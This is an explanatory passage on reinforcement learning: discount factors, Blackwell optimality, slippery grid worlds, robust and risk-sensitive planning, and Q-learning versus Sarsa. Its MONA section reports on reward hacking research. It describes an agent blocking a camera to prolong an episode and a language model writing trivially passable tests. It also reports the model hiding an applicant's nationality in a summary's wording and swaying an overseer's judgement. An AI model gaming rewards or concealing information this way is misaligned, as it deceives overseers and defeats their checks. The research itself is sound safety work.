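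The definition refers to "every optimal policy" because policies can tie. In the example with the reward of 6 and the loss of 8, taking the reward of 1 at once is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards. Grand-Clément and Petrik add a third action worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is less than 1 everywhere else. A program solving the problem at γ = 3/4 might return this action, although it is not Blackwell-optimal. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4, not 1/2. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, earlier papers often missed this distinction.

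### How close to 1 is close enough

Finding the exact Blackwell discount factor may require comparing a huge number of policies, so researchers look for an upper bound they can calculate from the size of the problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik start from the polynomial whose roots are the crossing points of two policies. They show that 1 is also a root, and then apply a theorem from number theory that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together, so no crossing point can be arbitrarily close to 1.

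The resulting bound is very conservative. For the six-cell grid with p = 0.2, with G and the pit treated as a single end state, it guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only if 1 − γ is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷¹, while the true threshold is 0.775.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on this by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to much smaller polynomials. For n states, whole-number rewards of at most W in absolute value and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, it is enough that

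(1 − γ)/γ < 1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · B)

where B is the largest binomial coefficient of n + 1. On the six-cell grid n = 6, W = 10, M = 5 and B = 35, so the right-hand side is 1/4,375,000. This corresponds to a planning horizon of about 4.4 million moves, while the true threshold corresponds to one of about 4.4 moves. Value iteration would need about 20 million sweeps to guarantee a hundredfold reduction of the error at such a γ.

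No general bound can be much better, because some problems have thresholds extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one that works like climbing a ladder. At the bottom, the agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or attempt to climb, for a reward of −1. Each step up succeeds with probability 1/M and otherwise sends the agent back to the bottom. At the top, the agent receives a reward of 1 per move forever. With ten states and M = 10, the agent must succeed nine times in a row, which takes a billion attempts on average. Climbing is better than waiting only if the planning horizon is longer than about a billion moves.

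Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result that a planning horizon of 8Wn³ is enough to find a policy with the best average reward in deterministic problems. Guaranteeing Blackwell optimality is harder because, even in these problems, the horizon it requires can grow faster than any power of the number of states.

Using Blackwell optimality amounts to choosing γ arbitrarily close to 1, so it favours a larger total reward however long the agent must wait for it. If the exit in the stay-or-leave problem gave a reward of one million, staying for a reward of 1 per move would still be Blackwell-optimal, although the agent would need a million moves to collect as much as it could have had by leaving at once.

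### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

If the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities, it can get better results by planning with a γ below the correct value. Suppose the correct γ is 0.9, and the agent can either take a reward of 6 immediately or go through one of ten doors. Each door leads, on the next move, to a reward of 10 with probability 1/2 and to nothing otherwise. A door is therefore worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent should take the 6.

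Suppose the agent doesn't know these probabilities and has tried each door twice. There is a 94% chance that at least one door gave a reward both times. The agent then estimates this door's value at 9, goes through it and gets 1.5 less on average than if it had taken the 6. If it had planned with γ = 0.5, it would have valued even a door that always gave a reward at only 5, and would have taken the 6.

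With 50 tries per door, the chance of being misled at γ = 0.9 falls to about 7%, so there is less to gain from a low γ. A low γ also has a drawback that more data can't remove. If one of the doors really gave a reward every time, it would be worth 9, but an agent that plans with γ = 0.5 would never use it.

Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2015 by bounding the planning loss, which is the return an agent gives up by following a policy computed from an estimated model with a reduced γ. The return is measured in the real MDP with the original γ. Their bound has one term for the agent's short-sightedness and one for errors in the model, and only the model-error term disappears as the amount of data grows. *POMRL* (2022) uses the same measure of loss.

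*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes tests on randomly generated MDPs. The data sets came in four sizes, from 5 to 50 random walks of ten moves each, with 1,000 data sets of each size. Intermediate values of γ worked best, and the best value rose with the amount of data. A low γ can help because fewer policies can be optimal, whatever the estimated model, so errors in the model can lead to fewer wrong policies. In the example with the doors, only one policy can be optimal at any γ below 0.6.

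Later work extends the argument to other kinds of missing information. The results of *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) support a shorter horizon especially when the agent can't fully observe its state. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the same trade-off for programs that infer the rewards from a few expert demonstrations.

But a short horizon can keep the agent from gathering information it needs. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that counts only rewards with one that also values information. On two tasks that call for several observations before the agent acts, both planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9, because discounting made the value of later observations negligible. At γ = 0.99, the planner that values information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher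 on one task and 22 points higher on the other.

### Part of the problem or a tuning parameter

These results support treating γ as a tuning parameter, set to whatever value gives the best policy in practice. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) also supports this view. In its experiments, a neural-network agent failed at a task of limited length when γ was above 0.99, even though the goal was to maximize the undiscounted total reward. Its method keeps γ at a level the algorithm can handle and learns a substitute reward that makes the short-sighted agent pursue the long-term total. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

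Each of these cases, however, has a second measure of success that doesn't change when the programmer adjusts γ. Jiang and colleagues use the return at the original γ, and *Reward Tweaking* uses the total reward. The two views are therefore compatible as long as we distinguish the discount factor used to judge policies, which is part of the problem, from the one used to compute them, which is a setting of the algorithm.

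Problems arise when a program has only one γ and nobody has said whether it is part of the task or a setting to tune. Suppose a programmer tests the stay-or-leave robot for 1,000 moves and compares total rewards. Staying earns 1,000 and leaving earns 100, so the test favours a γ above 0.99. If the robot was supposed to finish its job and leave, the test gives the wrong answer, and tuning γ won't reveal the error. The mistake is in the rewards, and a high γ makes the agent exploit it.

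### MONA: a short horizon as a safety measure

If a long horizon lets an agent exploit mistakes in its rewards, a short one might prevent this. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applies this idea to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by behaving in a way its designer would not want. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, which earn the high reward only in combination. An agent that maximises only its next reward has no incentive to prepare such a plan.

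With γ = 0, however, an agent at S on the six-cell grid has no reason to go anywhere, because no move from there gives an immediate reward. MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") therefore adds a second reward, the approval of an overseer (a person or a program) who judges how much each action will help in the future. The agent picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. At S, with p = 0.2, an overseer who knows the optimal values for γ = 0.9 would give 7.29 for moving up and 5.4 for moving right, so the agent would take the detour. An overseer who believed that p was 0.05 would give 8.1 for moving right, and the agent would step onto the ice.

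Farquhar and colleagues test MONA on a grid world called Camera Dropbox, adapted from a 2015 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong. The agent should push one of two blocks into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole. But the agent can push a block in front of the camera and then get both blocks into the hole, for almost twice the reward. As in the stay-or-leave problem, the agent gains by keeping the episode going.

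The grid is small enough for tabular value iteration. Since the table after k sweeps describes an agent with k moves left, the researchers can set the horizon by limiting the number of sweeps. They use the values of a policy that pushes in one block and leaves the camera alone as the approval. An agent with a one-step horizon behaves the same way as that policy, but an agent with a long enough horizon blocks the camera.

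Farquhar and colleagues then add random noise to the approval to imitate an overseer with poor foresight. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needs to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still does the task well, without blocking the camera, over a range of horizons.

An ordinary discount factor could also discourage the hack, but less reliably. Suppose the intended solution takes 5 moves and the hack delivers its two blocks on moves 10 and 15. Ignoring the small penalty per step, the hack is better only if γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ exceeds 1, which happens when γ is above 0.908. If the second block were worth 100 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.62. Farquhar and colleagues point out that discounting gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, whereas a fixed horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond it.

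They also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. In the other, it summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to encode the nationality in the summary's wording. Models trained with MONA did neither, although they received the same rewards at each step.

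### What MONA gives up and what it leaves open

The main drawback is that the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

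MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. The agent also has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of its current action.

How the overseer chooses the approval matters as much as the short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the optimal value of the next state, the myopic agent follows an optimal policy. In Camera Dropbox, the optimal policy for the given rewards is to block the camera, so this approval would lead the agent to block it. The experiment avoided this by taking the approval from a policy already known to behave well. A real overseer usually has no such policy, and random noise may poorly imitate mistakes that an agent can learn to exploit.

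In the loan task, the hack returned when approval was based on letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. The agent learned to express the nationality through the tone of its summary, which swayed the copy's decision. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

A horizon between one step and the whole episode offers no strict guarantee either. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the best path and earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. An agent with a short horizon could similarly start a hack by chance, because the first part earns reward by itself, and then carry out the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, but it keeps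 them from proving that a given horizon prevents every hack that takes more steps.

A more basic objection is that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 essay in which Richard Ngo questions the value of myopic training because a model may learn to pursue goals of its own. They accept that such a model might attempt reward hacks that its training never encouraged. The objection doesn't apply to the Camera Dropbox agent, whose policy is computed directly from a table, so that experiment can't test it.

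## How random transitions change the best policy

On the six-cell grid, changing the slip probability p can change the best route, just as changing γ can. The two interact because how much risk an agent should accept depends on how heavily it discounts future rewards.

### The critical slip probability

From S, crossing the ice is worth γ(10 − 20p), since the agent reaches X after one move and then either gains or loses 10. The detour is worth 10γ³ whatever the ice is like. The two routes tie when

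p = (1 − γ²)/2

Below this critical slip probability the agent should cross the ice, and above it the agent should take the detour.

| γ | Planning horizon | Critical slip probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 |

When γ is close to 1, the critical value is close to 1 − γ, so an agent with a planning horizon of 100 moves accepts a risk of up to about 1 in 100. If p is 0.5 or more, crossing the ice has zero or negative value, and the detour is better at every γ above 0.

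All these agents maximise expected return and are neutral to risk, but a more patient agent tolerates less risk on the ice because it gains less by saving time. We can write the tie as 20p = 10(1 − γ²). The left side is the expected loss from the risk, because a fall turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10. The right side is the gain from reaching the goal two moves earlier, which is 7.5 at γ = 0.5, 1.9 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.2 at γ = 0.99, while the expected loss stays the same.

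A higher γ has the opposite effect when the risky option takes longer: it makes the agent accept more risk. Suppose the agent can take a safe reward of 1 immediately, or walk to an icy cell and, on its third move, receive −10 with probability p and 10 otherwise. The risky option is worth γ²(10 − 20p), which exceeds 1 if p is below 0.30 at γ = 0.5 and below 0.44 at γ = 0.9.

The critical slip probability also depends on the penalty for falling into the pit. At γ = 0.9, it would be 0.19 with no penalty and about 0.017 with a penalty of 100. A penalty for each move can replace discounting. At γ = 1, with a penalty of c per move, the routes have equal value when p = c/10. A penalty of 0.1 per move therefore gives almost the same critical probability as γ = 0.99.

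### Slips that only cost time

The effect of a failed move matters more than how often moves fail. The exam question *MDPs and RL* has two corridors in which half of all moves fail, with γ = 1. In one corridor, a failed move leaves the agent where it is. The agent eventually reaches the far exit, so the start has the same value as the reward there, 10. In the other, a failed move takes the agent into a side exit with no reward. The agent must succeed three times in a row, so a reward of 1 at the end is worth only 1/8 at the start.

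The same change makes a large difference on the six-cell grid. If a failed move from X left the agent in X instead of dropping it into the pit, crossing the ice would be worthwhile as long as the failure probability was below (1 − γ²)/(1 − γ³), which is 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 0.67 at γ = 0.99. The threshold hardly depends on γ because failures would then only delay the agent, as the detour does.

### Pushing into a wall

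Noise can make an action optimal that would be pointless in a deterministic world. For example, a cell might have the goal (+1) above it, a pit (−1) to its right, and walls to its left and below. Moves go in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slip to each side with probability 0.1.

Moving up looks like the obvious choice. It reaches the goal with probability 0.8, slips into the pit with probability 0.1, and bumps into the left wall with probability 0.1, after which the agent tries again. Its value V satisfies V = 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1γV, so

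V = 0.7/(1 − 0.1γ)

The agent can also push into the left wall. The slips then go up or down, so it can't fall into the pit. On each push it has a 10% chance of slipping up into the goal, and otherwise it stays where it is. This is worth

V = 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ)

| γ | Up | Into the left wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.769 | 0.526 |
| 0.99 | 0.777 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 1.000 |

Pushing into the wall is better than moving up when γ is above 0.968, though it can look like a bug. It takes ten moves on average but always ends at the goal, whereas moving up ends in the pit one time in nine.

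At γ = 1, a penalty of more than 0.025 per move makes moving up the best action again. With a penalty of c per move, moving up has value (0.7 − c)/0.9 and pushing has value 1 − 10c, and the two are equal at c = 0.025.

### The 4×3 world

The best-known grid of this kind comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The numbers here are from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in the third edition and may differ in other editions. The letters mark three cells discussed below.

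| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| | | | +1 |
| | wall | A | −1 |
| start | | B | C |

Every move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. There is no discounting, and each step in a cell without an exit gives a reward of −0.04. If the agent follows the obvious plan of going up twice and then right three times, without adjusting to where it lands, it reaches the +1 exit only about 33% of the time.

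At B, the agent has to choose between a short route up past the −1 exit and a long way round to the left. The short route takes at least three moves and the long one at least seven. At a step reward of −0.04 the long way is better, by 0.611 to 0.593. Russell and Norvig show how the policy changes with the step reward:

| Step reward | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | go to the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |
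| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | take the shortest route to +1, past the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | take the long way from B, but accept some risk in A and C |
| −0.0221 to 0 | take no risk at all |
| above 0 | never leave |

In the no-risk policy, the agent pushes into the central wall at A and into the bottom edge at C until it slips sideways. Solving the Bellman equations shows that the best action changes at a step reward of −0.0274 in A and −0.0221 in C. These thresholds are close in magnitude to the 0.025 in the single-cell example, and the reason is the same.

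The calculation also confirms the printed boundary of −0.0850, but it puts the other two at about −0.4526 and −1.6497. At B, the best policy switches between the short and the long route at a step reward of about −0.045, so the cautious long route is only just the best choice at the usual −0.04.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) uses the same ranges and summarizes the pattern as a policy that becomes more conservative as conditions improve. The same effect appears on the six-cell grid, but here a penalty per step replaces discounting. The step reward changes the policy only because the moves are noisy. Without noise, the short route from B would be better than the long one for every negative step reward. Russell and Norvig point out that a time limit can also change the decision, as it does on the six-cell grid. With three moves left, an agent at B must go up to have any chance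 of reaching +1.

Some versions apply the step reward to moves between cells but not to the move into an exit. Hahsler solves the grid this way in *MDP*, and every value rises by 0.04 while the optimal policy stays the same. He also tests a simple policy that always goes up to the top row and then right. In 1,000 simulated episodes from the start cell, it averaged 0.70, compared with the optimal value of 0.745. From C, it goes straight into the −1 exit and averages −0.87, while the optimal policy is worth 0.43. A policy that ignores noise can therefore be nearly optimal from the start cell but very bad in a cell the agent seldom visits.

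### DiscountGrid

DiscountGrid, one of the teaching grids that John DeNero and Dan Klein developed at the University of California, Berkeley, lets students change all three parameters.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | |
| | wall | | | |
| | wall | +1 | wall | +10 |
| start | | | | |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The agent can walk along the cliff in the bottom row or go round by the top. Swarthmore College's *Lab 5* asks students to find settings that produce each of five policies, or to state that a policy is impossible. "Noise" is the total probability of slipping to one side or the other, and the "living reward" is the step reward. All five policies are possible, for example with these settings:

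| Target policy | γ | Noise | Living reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near exit, along the cliff | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Near exit, avoiding the cliff | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Far exit, along the cliff | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Far exit, avoiding the cliff | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Neither exit | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 |

In these settings, the discount factor determines which exit the agent takes, the noise determines the path, and the living reward determines whether it leaves. With a living reward of 2 and γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 20, more than either exit. On another grid in the same lab, the living reward also affects the path, and lowering it from 0 to −1 sends the agent along a route that risks a negative exit.

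The default setting, γ = 0.9 with a noise of 0.2 and no living reward, gives the fourth policy. From the start, going up is worth 2.93 and going right along the cliff only 0.85. In the cell to the right of the start, the best action is to push up into the wall, which is worth 2.00, compared with 1.66 for moving right and 1.39 for moving left. Wall-pushing is best at a lower γ here than in the single-cell example because the cliff's penalty is ten times that of the pit in that example.

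Changing the discount factor can't always produce the desired policy. BridgeGrid, another exercise in the lab, has a narrow bridge between exits worth +1 and +10, with drops of −100 on both sides. At a noise of 0.2, the last step onto the +10 exit has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. No discount factor makes the crossing worthwhile, because discounting shrinks this number but can't make it positive. Reducing the noise does work, and at γ = 0.9 the agent crosses if the noise is below about 0.017.

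### FrozenLake

In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. *ORVIT* (2025) uses it as a test problem, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. Falling into a hole ends the episode. Without discounting or a time limit, the value of a cell is therefore the probability of reaching the goal from there. Random slips make some routes better than others, since without them every route that avoids the holes would be equally good. A discount factor or time limit makes slow, safe behaviour less attractive. *ORVIT* uses limits of 40 and 80 moves.

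The amount of noise differs between studies, so their success rates are not directly comparable. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9 and to each side with probability 0.05. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses 0.7 and 0.15. It also gives the agent some probability of climbing out of a hole. On its map, the best route avoids the hole if escape is unlikely and crosses it if escape is likely. The slip probability can stay at 0.3 throughout, so the best route changes only because the consequences of a fall change.

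### Planning with the wrong probabilities

Value iteration finds the best policy for the transition probabilities it is given, even if they are wrong. Suppose the agent on the six-cell grid plans with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, but the true slip probability is 0.2. It expects a return of 8.1 from the ice and 7.29 from the detour, so it crosses the ice. Its actual expected return is 5.4, which is 1.89 less than the detour's. More sweeps don't help, because the calculated values are already exact for p = 0.05.

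The opposite mistake leads to a smaller loss in this case. An agent that plans with p = 0.2 when the true value is 0.05 takes the detour and loses only 0.81. In general, a wrong belief about p causes no loss if it is on the same side of the critical value of 0.095 as the true p. For example, an agent that believes p is 0.12 when it is really 0.4 still has an optimal policy, even though its model is very inaccurate. If the belief is on the other side, the loss is 18 times the distance between the true p and 0.095.

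Errors in the agent's estimate of p compound when it has to take the same risk several times. With five icy cells in a row, an agent that believes p = 0.05 expects to get across 77% of the time. If p is really 0.2, it succeeds only 33% of the time.

Even if the agent knows the correct failure rate, its plan can be unsafe if it is wrong about where a slip leads. If it knows that 20% of moves from X fail but thinks that a failed move leaves it in place, it values the ice at 8.8 from S. The true value is still 5.4 if failed moves end in the pit.

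An agent may not know how accurate its estimate of p is, because it has made too few crossings or the ice has changed since. If it is risk-neutral and crosses only once, it can decide using only the probability-weighted average of the possible values of p. For example, if p is either 0.05 or 0.2, the agent should take the detour when it considers 0.2 more than 30% likely, because the average is then above 0.095.

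### Robust planning

Robust planning doesn't require probabilities for the different models. The designer specifies a set of transition probabilities that might be true, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. The Bellman optimality equation gets an extra minimum:

V(s) = max over a of min over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

The minimum runs over the allowed probabilities for that state and action. Robust value iteration still converges, because if no value changes by more than d, the discounted worst-case average changes by at most γd.

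If p may be anything from 0.05 to 0.2 on the six-cell grid, the robust agent plans for 0.2 and takes the detour. Compared with crossing the ice, the detour is worse by 0.81 if p is 0.05 and better by 1.89 if p is 0.2. The choice depends heavily on the range, since the agent would cross the ice with an upper limit of 0.09 but not with 0.10. The equation can also be too pessimistic on larger grids, because it allows the worst case to occur in every cell at once. Even if only one of five icy cells can be dangerous at a time, the agent plans as if all five were.

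Robust planning can help when an agent learns in a world without noise but is tested in a noisy one. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) trains agents on a 4×6 grid modelled on FrozenLake, where every move succeeds, and tests them on a slippery version. The ordinary algorithm learns the shortest path, which is best in the training world but risky once moves can slip. The robust algorithm does better because it is designed to allow for deviations from the training world, so it learns a longer, safer path.

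*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tests a planner that uses simulated runs instead of full sweeps and assumes more slipping than there is. On FrozenLake, with 4,000 simulations, an assumed slip probability of 0.3 and a true one of 0.1, the best robust version reached the goal in 58% of runs. The robust planner beat the ordinary one under two of the three ways of defining the set of possible models, but not under the third, so planning for a worst case does not by itself guarantee better results.

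Those two versions also did better than the ordinary planner when the assumed and true slip probabilities matched. The paper suggests that robustness may encourage more reliable decisions. Robust planning can't have this advantage in general, because no policy beats the exact optimum for the correct model. If both planners aim for the highest success rate, the ordinary one must have lost because its limited simulations didn't find the best policy. Robustness may therefore help partly by protecting against search errors.

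Learning a robust policy from experience is harder than planning one because the learner, unlike in ordinary Q-learning, needs the average under the worst allowed probabilities but samples moves from the real ones. It must therefore estimate additional quantities that describe the worst case. In a small cliff experiment, *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses 60 blocks of 100,000 moves each. The robust learner uses half of each block to fit these quantities and the other half to update its Q-values, while ordinary Q-learning updates on all six million moves.

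Caution can also prevent an agent from learning that the caution is unnecessary. Suppose an agent initially considers all values of p equally likely and has seen only safe crossings. If it plans with its average estimate of p, it prefers the ice after 9 crossings. If it plans with a value that p has only a 10% probability of exceeding, it needs 23 crossings, which it may never make unless it explores.

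*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the agent's caution as it learns. In a FrozenLake variant with a shortcut of unknown risk, agents that planned for bad cases tended to avoid the shortcut and lost less early on. The version with adjustable caution lost less overall than a standard method that plans with a randomly drawn plausible model, whether the comparison used the true probabilities or a cautious criterion.

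### Risk-sensitive agents

A risk-sensitive agent judges a policy by something other than its average return, even if it knows the transition probabilities exactly. One common criterion is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst cases, for example the worst 10%. On the six-cell grid with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, half of the worst tenth of crossings end in the pit. The returns in that tenth average 0, so an agent using this criterion takes the detour, although the ice has the higher expected return. Its critical slip probability is 0.0095, a tenth of the risk-neutral value.

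*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) tests CVaR and a related criterion on a cliff walk where the penalty for a fall is 100 and the agent has a 20% chance of sliding on each sideways move next to the cliff. All three risk-averse algorithms learned a longer path than the best one for a risk-neutral agent.

Another criterion gives extra weight to bad outcomes through an exponential function:

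−(1/θ) · ln E[exp(−θ · return)]

The parameter θ sets the degree of caution. As θ approaches 0, the score approaches the ordinary expected return. With θ = 0.1, p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, crossing the ice scores 6.75 instead of its expected return of 8.1, and the detour still scores 7.29 because its return is certain. The slip probability above which the detour is better falls from 0.095 to 0.037.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two algorithms based on this criterion on a 4×12 cliff walk. The penalty is 1 per step and 30 for a fall. The slip probability is 0.02 in the row next to the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and 0 in the top row. Ordinary Q-learning tends to learn the short route along the cliff. Even if every slip there ended in a fall, an agent passing the ten cells above the cliff would fall in only about 18% of episodes. With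 θ = 0.0001, one of the new algorithms behaves much like ordinary Q-learning. With θ = 10, both new algorithms tend to learn routes farther from the cliff. The algorithms optimise a simpler substitute for the exponential criterion, so this behaviour had to be tested.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) note in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that risk-sensitive and robust planning are closely related. The exponential score of 6.75 for the ice is also the answer to a worst-case problem in which an opponent can raise the slip probability above 0.05 but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The opponent's best choice is about 0.24, which lowers the expected return to 4.65, and the penalty adds back 2.10, for a total of 6.75. A cautious agent with a correct model can therefore behave exactly like a risk-neutral agent that allows for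 errors in its model.

Lin and colleagues combine a risk-sensitive form of Q-learning with a second learner that minimises the number of moves. On a 5×5 grid, the agent must get around a barrier of three hazardous cells. It chooses a direction and one of two modes. In normal mode, it moves as intended with probability 0.7. In shield mode, that probability falls to 0.6, but the agent stays in place if a move would take it into a hazard.

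After 150,000 training moves in each of 100 runs, the learned policies had zero probability of entering a hazard within 60 decisions. Two competing methods with access to the same modes had high probabilities of entering one and reached the goal less often. This result depends on the shield, a safe mode that the designers provided. To pass the barrier, the agent must go through a cell next to a hazard, where every action in normal mode has at least a 5% chance of moving into the hazard. The algorithm learned when to use the safe mode, which is easier than learning to stay safe in a noisy world without one. The theoretical guarantee covers only the policy that learning approaches in the limit, without exploration, and not the moves the agent makes while learning.

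## Randomness in the world and in the agent's own actions

An agent's move can fail because of randomness in the world, as when it slips on ice, or because its own machinery carries out a different action from the one its program selected. An outside observer may see the same falls equally often in both cases. But a learning program can arrive at opposite policies depending on whether it records the selected action or the executed one after each failure.

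### One fault, two records

Suppose the ice at X is dry, so p = 0, but the robot has a fault. Whenever the robot stands on X, the fault has a 20% chance of replacing the chosen move with "down", which takes the robot into the pit. An agent that chooses "right" at X therefore reaches G 80% of the time and falls 20% of the time, as it did with p = 0.2. At γ = 0.9, the detour again has the higher value, 7.29 compared with 5.4.

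After a fall, the program can record either the action it selected, "right", or the action the robot executed, "down". If it records the selected action, each fall lowers the entry for moving right from X. The fault then counts as part of the transition probabilities, like a slip, so Q-learning learns the same values as on the slippery ice and the robot takes the detour.

If the program records the executed action, a fall updates the entry for moving down, which converges to −10. Every move recorded as "right" did go right, so the entry for moving right converges to 10. The ice route then gets a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot chooses to cross, but it earns only 5.4 on average. More experience doesn't help, because the table is already correct for a robot without the fault.

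The convergence theorem holds whether the program records the action it chose ("try to go right") or the action the robot carried out ("go right"), but the two records describe different MDPs. Which record is more useful depends on how long the fault will last. If a mechanic repairs the robot after training, the ice is worth 9, but a program that recorded the actions it chose will keep taking a detour worth 7.29.

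### Sarsa

Sarsa updates towards the value of the action taken next, not the best one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here a′ is the action that the agent takes in s′. The name lists what each update uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

On the faulty robot, if both algorithms record executed actions, Sarsa and Q-learning both learn a value of 10 for moving right from X and −10 for moving down. They learn different values for moving right from S. After that move, the robot's next action is "right" four times out of five, which gives Sarsa a sample of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Otherwise it is "down", which gives a sample of −9. The average is 5.4, so Sarsa takes the detour.

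| Algorithm | Recorded action | Value of the ice from S | Route | Actual expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | intended | 5.4 | detour | 7.29 |
| Q-learning | executed | 9 | ice | 5.4 |
| Sarsa | executed | 5.4 | detour | 7.29 |

Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm because it learns the values of the policy the agent follows, including its random moves. Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn the values of the optimal policy while the agent follows another one. If the agent always takes the greedy action, the two updates are identical.

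Sarsa's values depend on the agent's behaviour, so its convergence theorem needs an extra condition on exploration. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) prove in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that Sarsa's table converges to Q* with probability 1 under much the same conditions as Q-learning's, provided that the agent's choices also become greedy in the limit. The agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often.

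An ε-greedy agent can satisfy both demands by setting ε to c/n on its nth visit to a state, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. Because each state has its own count, ε stays high in cells that the agent seldom visits. If ε depended on the number of episodes instead, it would fall in those cells too.

If ε stays constant, Sarsa converges to the values of the best policy among those that explore at that rate. To prove this, Singh and colleagues construct a second MDP in which the agent ranks the actions in each state and the environment then picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on rank. The agent's exploration becomes part of the transition probabilities, and the optimal policy of the new MDP is the best exploring policy for the old one. They also point out that, awkwardly, the step sizes must shrink to 0, so in the limit the agent keeps exploring but no longer learns from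 what it finds.

The best action can depend on how much the agent explores. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, Singh and colleagues compare two actions worth 75.8 and 74.9 to an agent that never explores. When half of the agent's moves are exploratory, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, and the second action becomes the better one because the first leads to a state where a random choice can greatly reduce the return.

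The same reversal occurs on the six-cell grid without the fault, if the slip probability is just below its critical value of 0.095. For p = 0.09, γ = 0.9 and a constant ε of 0.1, solving the equations gives these values:

| | Ice from S | Detour from S | Average return while exploring | Average return once exploration stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7.38 | 7.29 | 6.82 | 7.38 |
| Sarsa | 6.85 | 7.04 | 6.99 | 7.29 |

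An exploratory move at X can take the agent straight down into the pit. Sarsa includes this danger in the value of the ice, so it learns to take the detour. It earns more reward than Q-learning while the agent explores, but less once exploration stops.

### Cliff Walking

Sutton and Barto's Cliff Walking, the best-known comparison of the two algorithms, shows the effect on a larger scale. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start in the bottom left corner and the goal in the bottom right. The ten cells between them are a cliff. A step into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. Every other move has a reward of −1. Rewards are not discounted. The agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so all the randomness comes from exploration, with ε fixed at 0.1.

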